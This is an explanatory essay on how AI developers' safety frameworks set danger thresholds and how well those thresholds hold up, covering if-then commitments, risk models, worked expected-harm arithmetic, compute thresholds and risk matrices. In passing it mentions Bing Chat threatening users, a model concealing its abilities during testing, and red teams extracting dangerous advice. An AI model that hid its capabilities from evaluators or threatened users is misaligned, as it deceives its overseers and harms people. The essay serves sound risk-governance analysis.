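# How AI Safety Frameworks Are Tested for Scientific Grounding, and How Their Revisions Are Checked

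## What a safety framework claims, and what would make it scientific

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its AI models. The developer names the dangers it watches for, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, describes how capable a model must become before each danger is serious, and sets out the safeguards it will then put in place. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

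### Where frameworks came from

The idea came from ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it asked each developer to state what level of ability it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. In its view, a good policy also had to cover how the developer would catch early warnings, whether it would pause if protections fell behind, and how outsiders could tell that it was keeping its commitments.

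Anthropic (2023) adopted the first such policy, effective 19 September. It covered only catastrophes, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A chess program was ASL-1, and Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without people. Each level brought stricter security and stricter conditions for release, and Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. It admitted to "building the airplane while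 flying it" and left ASL-4 undefined.

Governments then turned one company's practice into a common pledge. Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. They agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, to explain how they had chosen them, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

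METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All but Magic and NVIDIA are among the sixteen original signatories listed by the UK government. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, are missing from METR's list.

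All twelve documents describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to full elicitation (a serious effort in testing to bring out the most a model can do) in seven. Several companies therefore promise oversight of a process without promising that the tests in it will be good.

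### One commitment, from threshold to decision

Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments, which are promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model reaches a specific threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea, analyzes one in detail in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His example is about a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

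He starts by defining the threshold. The model crosses it if its advice would give someone with a college education, no specialist experience, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe.

The ideal test would give some novices the model and others only the internet, then count how many in each group succeed. Nobody can run it, since success would mean releasing the weapon. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play a future AI over chat to see where novices most need help, then turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. The cheapest option, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering these is much easier than coaching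 a novice through the real task, so a model that does badly is probably some way from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be near it. Developers can allow for this uncertainty by leaving a buffer and acting when the tests suggest that the threshold is close.

Because of this danger, the developer may release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A red team, people whose job is to break the release safeguards, tries to get dangerous help from the model and certifies the safeguards only if they fail to get it.

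If the developer cannot provide both kinds of protection, it does not deploy or even store the model until it can. In practice, this probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company had been preparing the safeguards ahead of need and might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that the company could not rule out that the model had crossed it. Anthropic was therefore applying safeguards unless it could show they weren't needed, which reverses the burden of proof in the rule Karnofsky describes.

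### Five kinds of claim

Several claims sit inside a commitment like this one, and they need different evidence.

| Kind of claim | In the weapons example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Expert-level advice from a model would let many more people build such a weapon | Novices with a human expert at their side still fail, or some other barrier stops them |
| Measurement | The test detects whether a model can give that advice | A model fails, then succeeds with better prompting or tools; or it passes on memorised answers |
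| Effectiveness | The safeguards keep the advice and the weights from attackers | A red team extracts the advice or gets at the weights |
| Procedural | The developer will test on time and hold the model back if it must | Late tests, skipped steps, a launch without the promised safeguards |
| Value judgement | The risk that remains is acceptable | Nothing decisive: people can agree on the facts and still refuse the risk |

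The causal claim is easy to overlook because it comes first and sounds like common sense. It is partly about the world outside the model. Karnofsky points out that tight control of key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. If so, even a perfectly accurate test would detect an ability that does little harm. Anthropic acknowledged in its first policy that disagreements about threat models remained.

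Evidence can narrow the estimate of residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, and show when a developer's conduct does not match its stated tolerance. But it cannot settle the value judgement, such as whether a 10 percent chance is the right threshold or whether thousands of deaths is the right size of catastrophe to plan around. This is one reason the Seoul text asks companies to set thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate.

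A framework can hold up on one of these claims and fail on another. The clearest record of this is Anthropic's October 2024 review of its policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). One round of evaluations finished three days late, which broke the procedure, but Anthropic says the delay gave its teams time to improve elicitation, so the measurement got better. Anthropic also replaced the autonomy tasks specified in the policy with others that it considered a stronger test, which may have breached the policy's wording.

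Other evaluations had the opposite problem. Anthropic ran them as promised but left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. These evaluations would have passed a checklist audit, but their results could have understated what the model could do. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. This is a self-assessment, though a developer that only wanted to look good probably would not have published the lapses.

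### What it takes for a claim to be scientific

The standards that apply to these claims are the ordinary ones of empirical work, and five of them matter most.

A scientific claim has to be precise enough that evidence could show it is wrong. Anthropic's 2023 threshold for autonomy, a 50 percent aggregate success rate on a listed set of tasks, easily meets this standard. Its threshold for misuse, a "substantial" increase in risk, does not meet it on its own, because two honest people could look at the same results and disagree about whether the increase was substantial. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of wording throughout the twelve frameworks. It also found phrases like "may consider" attached to decisions as large as pausing development, which makes those commitments almost impossible to break.

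A test must measure the ability or risk it is supposed to measure, a property researchers call construct validity. A precise score does not guarantee this. For example, a score of 80 percent on a biology quiz is exact and reproducible, but it may be weak evidence of whether a novice could finish the laboratory work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a systematic study of harmlessness benchmarks, which found that many of them mostly reflected a model's general capability.

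A reader also needs to know roughly how often a test misses a dangerous model and how often it raises a false alarm over a harmless one. METR conceded in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught the warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. Tests for catastrophic ability are hard to calibrate because no one has a collection of models known to be past the threshold. A hospital, by contrast, can calibrate a blood test on patients whose illness it later confirms. Anthropic had a similar problem with the safety buffer in its first policy, which called for evaluations that would leave a sixfold margin of scaling. A year later, it reported that its techniques could not confidently make the predictions this required.

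Other people also have to be able to check the evidence. This is hard in biology and security, where publishing the details could do harm. Karnofsky mentions that researchers could not share the details of some experiments with human experts. Such secrecy may be justified, but when only the developer has seen a result, others can trust it only about as much as they trust the developer.

Finally, the developer should state in advance what would change its mind, so that anyone can check its later decisions against that rule. A footnote in Anthropic's first policy is a good example. The company could move a model down from ASL-3 if society's defences improved or if the dangerous information became widely available by other means, but not on the grounds that competitors had released equally dangerous models.

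Only the value judgement is exempt from part of this list, because it has no error rate. A developer can still state its risk tolerance precisely, show how it chose that tolerance, and say when it would revisit the choice.

### Should evidence come before action?

People in AI policy disagree about whether asking for more evidence is a good thing, though everything so far has assumed that it is. The disagreement directly affects how strict anyone should be with a framework.

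Casper and colleagues collect calls for "evidence-based" policy, many of them from the fight over SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom wanted an approach based on empirical evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted regulators to keep to existing rules until they understood the marginal risk, meaning what AI adds to the dangers of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors made the most careful version of the argument, asking for a high evidentiary standard only where policymakers pursue "highly committal" measures. The argument is a serious one, because a rule aimed at an imaginary danger can block real benefits, and there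 is no track record for calibrating estimates of unprecedented catastrophes.

Casper and colleagues reply that evidence has to be actively sought, and that the available evidence is skewed because companies hold much of it and disclose what suits them, while researchers study what is easy to measure. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A clean record is also poor evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades asking for more proof, and that five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose.

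*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) makes much the same case for a general audience, using the same tobacco history and several of the same studies, so it is better read as a restatement than as independent support. It adds a useful comparison with laboratory mice, which often behave differently from wild mice, as a model may behave differently outside the benchmark.

The tobacco history shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that Bommasani and his co-authors are doing so. A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument, but the argument may still be right. Bias can also run the other way, and Hiscott herself notes the suspicion that AI companies play up the risks to look like the only people able to manage them.

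The stronger part of the reply distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. They argue that the same ignorance is a reason to hurry with process rules, since registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection help produce the missing evidence. They call the downside of wrongly requiring a company to register "practically negligible". That is plausible for paperwork, but they do not measure it, and an independent risk assessment would cost much more than registration.

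The two camps are closer on process than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors ask for a blueprint that maps possible conditions, such as a specific model capability, to candidate responses. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* notes that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. METR had designed that idea to suit both people who want a moratorium and people who think it is too early to worry. They can agree today on what observation would call for action without settling whether anyone will ever make it.

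But an if-then commitment goes beyond process measures such as testing and reporting. When a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to hold back a product, which is a substantive measure. The dispute about evidence then starts again inside the framework, over whether someone must show that the model is dangerous or the developer must show that it is not.

Precaution favours the second answer, for reasons that Stelling and colleagues give. Aviation and nuclear power became safer largely by learning from accidents. That method works badly where the first accident could be irreversible, where abilities may arrive before safeguards, and where a model might conceal what it can do during a test. A precautionary rule therefore does not need a previous disaster, a scientific consensus or an exact probability, but it does need a causal explanation specific enough to test, a burden in proportion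 to the strength of that explanation, and a condition for lifting the measure. Without these, "we cannot rule it out" would justify any restriction on any model indefinitely. The Opus 4 decision meets this standard fairly well. Anthropic named the danger, aimed the release restrictions narrowly at it, and said what finding could lead it to remove them, although Anthropic itself would make that finding.

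Requiring developers to show safety also has a limit. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever fully rule out a dangerous ability, because better prompting or later training might bring it out. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that ruling out one of its thresholds, for models that automate AI research, was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Developers could release no capable model if they had to prove beyond doubt that it lacked dangerous abilities. But if the burden fell on critics, a dangerous model could be in use while the argument went on. Any workable rule sets a standard of proof between these extremes, and the choice depends on how much worse one thinks a missed danger is than a false alarm.

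## How danger thresholds are derived from risk models

A developer has to decide what level of ability would make a model too dangerous. It can derive this threshold from a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how a model's ability could lead to harm, with probabilities where they can be estimated. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then modelling the paths to harm, and finally determining the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

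### From a harm to a threshold

Deriving a danger threshold starts with specifying which kind of harm counts, over what period and where. US regulators, for example, used to set separate caps on the risks from debris, toxic release and blast at a rocket launch, at 30 in a million each. They later replaced these with a single cap of 100 in a million, which allows about the same total risk because the three earlier caps added up to 90 in a million. For the period, a twelve-month window suits a company's planning but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

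The next step is to trace how the model could lead to harm. Nuclear and aviation engineers use event trees, which follow the consequences of a starting event forwards, and fault trees, which begin with a failure and work back to its causes. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers do the same and split each scenario into steps small enough to measure. One step might be a criminal group using a model to find software vulnerabilities. Current practice often falls short of this. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) criticizes selective testing and undocumented assumptions about priorities.

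Each step then needs two probabilities, one without the model and one with it. Records to calculate these from rarely exist, so experts have to estimate them. Campos and colleagues suggest asking cybersecurity experts which task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by 10 percentage points. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a fuller procedure, in which experts give a best guess and a range for each step at several levels of model ability, under a protocol meant to curb overconfidence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes a similar approach to cyberattacks. It starts from a baseline without AI, adds the model's effect, and links the steps in a Bayesian network, which represents how each event changes the probability of others. Sampling from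 the network then shows how uncertain the overall risk estimate is.

Experts may also overrate the risk of failures recently in the news. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) therefore describes using an expert's number as a starting estimate and revising it when new evaluation results come in.

The developer can now compare the estimate with a risk tolerance, the most risk that it or society will accept. Campos and colleagues prefer a tolerance stated as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a probability limit on a described event, such as no more than a 10 percent chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance, and that developers should publish their own until then. In early 2025 they found no developer that had published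 one, and outside raters score frameworks low on this point.

The last step turns the risk tolerance into thresholds that staff can check. Campos and colleagues pair a key risk indicator, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, with a key control indicator, a measure of how well the safeguards work, such as the number of conversations a month in which users get round the model's refusals. If the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own threshold, or development stops. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third. In practice, few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so developers mostly have to take the safeguards as given and limit the model's abilities.

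Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a developer must protect a model at "security level 3" once it scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The protection is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. A real developer would struggle to justify these numbers, and Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that such links between capability and risk are still hard to establish.

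### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with expected harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes using expected harm to sort systems into tiers, with responses fixed in advance. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose that people make 100 attempts a year at a biological attack, that 0.1 percent of attempts succeed, and that each success kills 10,000 people. Expected deaths are 100 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 1,000 a year. A new model raises the success rate to 0.3 percent, so expected deaths rise to 3,000. If the tolerance is 200 added deaths a year, safeguards must prevent 1,800 of the 2,000 added deaths, or 90 percent of the increase. In general:

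*added deaths = attempts × rise in success rate × deaths per success × (1 − share of the increase that safeguards remove)*

The same formula gives the capability threshold. At a tolerance of 200 added deaths, an AI model without safeguards can raise the success rate by at most 0.02 percentage points, from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. If safeguards remove 90 percent of the increase, the threshold is ten times as high, so the model can be capable of raising the rate by 0.2 percentage points without them.

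Changing only the number of attempts gives very different requirements.

| Attempts a year | Expected deaths without the model | Expected deaths with the model | Added deaths | Share of the increase that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 0% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 99% |

At ten attempts a year, the developer could release the model with no safeguards. At a thousand, the safeguards that were just good enough in the original case would let through ten times the tolerance. The developer is also badly placed to judge how many attempts to expect because, as Koessler and colleagues note, companies know what their models can do but governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. The number of attempts could also rise after release, because a capable model could lead more people to try. If the model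 also doubled attempts from 100 to 200, expected deaths would reach 6,000 and safeguards would have to remove 96 percent of the increase.

At these rates, the rise in success is too small to measure directly. A trial would need about 430,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions at the 5 percent significance level. Laboratory tasks avoid that problem, but someone then has to judge what the results mean for a real attack.

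Evidence can still rule out some inputs. The baseline in the example implies an average of one successful attack every ten years. At that rate, there is less than a 1 percent chance of going fifty years without one. If that had happened, the modeller would have to lower either the assumed number of attempts or their assumed success rate.

The average also obscures how the deaths would occur. In this example, an extra 200 expected deaths a year means one extra attack that kills 10,000 people about every fifty years. Someone might accept 200 scattered deaths a year and still reject the risk of such an attack. Regulators in other industries often set separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many.

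### How developers justify their thresholds

In practice, developers name a harm and describe a path to it, but do little to quantify the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes its members' practices in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Members look for credible paths to catastrophe through forecasts, expert consultations, workshops and tabletop exercises. Their risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numbers they do have often come from experts rather than historical data.

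Koessler and colleagues pointed out the same gap in 2024. Companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause a catastrophe, not how likely it was to do so. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may not get access to the model or society may improve its defences. It also leaves no way to calculate how good the safeguards must be. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Neither phrase specifies a number, such as the 90 percent in the worked example.

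The companies agree most about biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that all six members had a version of the same threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. The wording in force in mid-2025 differed in its details.

| Company | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with what |
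|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | "Material uplift", enough to produce and deploy a weapon reliably | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science background | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | "Significantly assist", with a "substantial increase" in the ability to cause mass casualties | Not stated in the threshold |
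| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed at complex laboratory work | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor | "Significantly lowers the barriers" | Currently available tools and information |
| OpenAI | A novice with basic technical training | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |

The Forum admits that "significant" has no agreed meaning, the same weakness as "substantial" in Anthropic's first policy. It also leaves open how test performance translates into risk, which the whole derivation depends on. Six companies that discuss their thresholds with each other are likely to choose similar ones, so their agreement is weak evidence that the threshold is right.

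The Forum's advice on using the threshold is more modest and easier to defend. Crossing it should mainly lead to further assessment or stronger safeguards, because information alone does not give a novice a laboratory or dangerous materials.

### What aviation and nuclear power do differently

In these older industries, the state sets the limit first. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues convert this to one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying.

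Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, describe a similar arrangement for nuclear power. American operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core stays below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below one in a million. British regulators rely more on the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle, under which an operator keeps reducing risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. In both countries, the regulator decides what risk is acceptable and the operator must prove that its plant complies, whereas AI developers mostly do both themselves.

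The comparison with nuclear power is limited. Nuclear engineers can draw on decades of data about component failures, and a power reactor has one well-defined use, whereas a general-purpose model has countless uses and many of its worst scenarios involve someone deliberately trying to cause harm.

Other industries have no single risk limit that AI developers could adopt. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A developer that promised to be "as safe as other industries" could therefore choose from a hundred-thousandfold range. AI developers can more easily adopt the practice of setting the limit before estimating the risk, so that a company cannot look at its estimate and then decide that this much risk is acceptable.

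### Training compute as a stand-in for risk

The EU AI Act uses a much simpler threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, counts as posing systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold ten times as high.

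The reasons for basing a threshold on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, are mostly practical. A developer can measure compute easily and forecast it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Compute also tracks ability to some extent, because much of the recent progress in AI came from larger training runs. Two auditors with the same records should arrive at nearly the same count, but they may disagree about whether uplift is "significant".

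The argument against using training compute as a threshold is that compute is not part of the risk calculation. It is a proxy for ability, which is itself only a proxy for risk, and it does not account for attackers, severity or safeguards. A developer with a more efficient training method could reach a dangerous ability without crossing the threshold. Better tools or more computation at the time of use can also make a model more capable after training. A large model may also fall under the rules despite having no dangerous skill.

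Koessler and colleagues conclude that compute should only be a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and they think the Act mainly uses it this way. Anthropic's first policy similarly required new evaluations each time training compute grew fourfold. This is a sensible use of a crude measure, but a dangerous model below the 10^25 threshold may escape scrutiny altogether. That is a worse error than flagging a harmless model above it, which only means some extra testing and paperwork for the provider. Regulators would therefore learn most about the threshold by testing models that fall just under it.

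### What the measurements leave out

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, treats the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the company infers it from test results and then assigns the model a safety level. She identifies six problems with this:

- Several models may do harm together even if each is safe alone, and the policy looks at one model at a time.
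- Counting only damage that a model directly causes leaves out indirect harm, such as an AI arms race that ends in conflict.
- The safety levels have no defined top, so developers can postpone the hardest measures to a level that nobody has specified.
- The figures that define a catastrophe, in deaths and dollars, have no rigorous justification.
- Red-teaming depends on the testers' skill and cannot cover every use, so a pass does not guarantee safety.
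- Developers need to be accountable for putting a model in the wrong class, especially when they rate a dangerous one too low.

The problems with combined models and red-teaming weaken the derivation most, because a developer could underestimate the harm a model adds while overestimating the protection its safeguards give. Leaving out indirect harm is easier to defend, because no risk model can include every effect. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit might cover only first-order effects, as long as the rule is clear. Kasirzadeh proposes international working groups of ethicists, economists, policymakers and others to address the figures that define a catastrophe, which rest on a value judgement.

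Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series of signed essays from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its warnings about human extinction from AI. They found that none of the frameworks stated an acceptable level of residual risk or described a process for estimating probabilities. They also object that developers treat a test result as the most a model can do, when it is only a lower bound on its capabilities.

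Their best example is persuasion. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Yet the same policy promised a compelling case that the threats Anthropic had not evaluated posed no substantial risk. It is hard to see how Anthropic could make that case for a danger it says it does not understand well enough.

Some of this criticism is out of date, and OpenAI has since replaced the version of its framework that the essay discusses. The essay also asserts, without argument, that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. But a reader can reject that forecast and still want to know how much risk a developer accepts.

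A developer might object that any number it gave would be wrong. Collman and colleagues reply that giving a number is useful partly because critics can then correct it, and that poor understanding should be expressed as a wide range. False precision is a harder objection to meet. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that nobody can list all the relevant events for frontier AI. A total that covers only the listed events may therefore be far too low, and nobody can tell by how much.

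Koessler and colleagues add that a company could exploit the uncertainty to reach the estimate it wants and make it look plausible. They suggest using outside assessors and having a different person estimate each step of the path to harm, which makes the total harder to manipulate. Other institutions do sometimes use estimates this uncertain. *Dark Speculation* notes that American insurers have to estimate losses from kinds of terrorist attacks that have never happened. Unlike an insurer, which can raise its premiums after a bad estimate, a developer has no way to undo a catastrophe.

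In the worked example, saying only that safeguards must remove 90 percent of the increase would be falsely precise. It is more honest to say that they must remove anywhere from none to 99 percent, depending on how many people try, and a government can see from that range what it needs to find out. But the range cannot settle whether to release the model. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use risk estimates to inform capability thresholds, but not to determine them, and rely mainly on the thresholds when making decisions. This is a reasonable compromise while the estimates are this poor, but only if developers publish the estimates, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether they informed anything.

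### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

The worked example counted only the added deaths, not the 1,000 that would have happened anyway. This follows the marginal-risk argument, under which a developer is responsible for the risk its model adds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this argument to models whose weights anyone can download. A release adds little risk if it only lets people do what they can already do easily by other means, while a release that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation.

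This makes sense, because restricting a model for giving advice that any search engine provides would be pointless. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions a similar principle in European transport regulation, where a new system must add no more risk than the existing state of the art.

The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* groups these into two kinds, a world without modern AI and a world that includes the riskiest models already available, and notes that developers are inconsistent about which one they mean.

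The choice can change the answer. Suppose two developers each release the model from the worked example without safeguards. Together they add 2,000 expected deaths a year, but each can truthfully say that its own release adds none, because the other's model has already raised the success rate to 0.3 percent.

Gradual progress can have the same effect. If ten successive models each add 190 expected deaths compared with the one before, each is within the tolerance of 200, but the total rises by 1,900. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Koessler and colleagues worry that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that some frameworks already let a developer lower its safeguards when a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

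Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* discussed the same problem using numbers. One side argued that, with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. The other imagined three developers with an independent 80 percent chance each. If that is the chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2 percent, and removing one developer lowers it to 96 percent. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. By this measure, a developer can look safer just because its competitors are more dangerous.

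A fixed baseline, such as the online resources of 2023, prevents this drift but goes out of date. The Forum points out that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a developer that is alone in keeping to an old standard may fall behind less careful competitors. Developers could report both a comparison with today's tools, which estimates what a single release will change, and a comparison with a fixed year, which shows how much risk the whole industry has added. No single developer can keep the industry's total within a tolerance, so a regulator would have to set a limit, or all developers would have to agree on one.

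## Whether a risk-classification scheme sorts systems correctly and consistently

Once a developer or regulator has set its thresholds, it has a scheme for sorting AI systems into classes. Outsiders can test whether systems in a higher class carry more risk, whether different assessors put the same system in the same class, and how the scheme handles dangers that fit no class.

### Three ways to classify

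| Design | Example | What decides the class | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered capability levels | Anthropic's AI Safety Levels; OpenAI's High and Critical | What a model can do | Stricter security and conditions for release |
| Classes by use | The EU AI Act | What a system is for | A ban, mandatory requirements, transparency duties or nothing |
| Catalogue of hazards | The MIT AI Risk Repository | The cause and kind of harm | Nothing directly |

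OpenAI's High category covers abilities that could widen existing routes to severe harm, and its Critical category covers abilities that could open new ones. Under the EU AI Act, the same software can belong to two classes depending on its use. appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study of German startups, gives the example of document analysis, which might be high-risk in human resources and low-risk in marketing. The MIT repository classifies risks collected from published work, rather than the systems that might cause them.

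### Does a higher class mean more risk?

A risk matrix is a grid that combines a rating for likelihood with a rating for severity. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that these grids can give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

A risk grid can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, a grid might score probability and severity from 0 to 1 and rate a hazard high if both scores are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise. Hazard A has a probability of 0.45 and a severity of 0.95, so its risk, measured as the product of the two, is 0.43. Hazard B scores 0.55 on both, so its risk is 0.30. B gets a high rating and A only a medium one, although A's risk is about 40 percent larger.

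How often this happens depends on the mix of hazards. If probability and severity are independent and evenly spread, this grid ranks about 5 percent of random pairs in the wrong order and gives another 37.5 percent the same rating. The ratings guarantee the correct order only when one hazard is rated high and the other low, which is true of one pair in eight. Cox found that typical matrices can unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of pairs.

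The results get much worse when more severe hazards are less likely. If severity always equals 0.75 minus probability, hazards with both values under 0.5 are rated low, and their risk (probability times severity) is between 0.125 and 0.141. All other hazards are rated medium, but their risk is below 0.125. Every hazard rated low is therefore riskier than every hazard rated medium, so random ratings would be more accurate. This matters for AI because misuse probably follows the same pattern, with many small frauds and very few attempts at mass killing.

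A better-designed grid reduces the problem but can't remove it. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a practitioner's blog post, explains that hazards of equal risk lie along a curve, while the cells of a grid have straight edges, so the two never match. Cox therefore set only minimal conditions. Every top-rated hazard should be a greater risk than every bottom-rated one, a small change shouldn't move a hazard from the bottom rating to the top, and hazards of equal risk should share a top or bottom rating wherever the grid allows it. Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid in three colours meets these conditions, with the top right cell red, the left column and bottom row green, and the rest yellow.

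In that grid, every hazard in the lowest probability band is green, however severe. With equal bands, a hazard with probability 0.3 and the maximum severity of 1 is green, while one that scores 0.35 on both is yellow even though it carries less than half the risk. Such a grid is therefore an unreliable way to identify rare catastrophes.

Capability levels sort models only by ability, so Cox's results about risk matrices don't transfer directly. The levels leave out how many people will try to misuse a model and how much damage each successful attempt would do. Two models at the same level can therefore carry very different risks, which is the loss of resolution that Cox described. Kasirzadeh calls Anthropic's levels an ordinal representation of catastrophic risk, meaning that they rank risks without measuring the differences between them.

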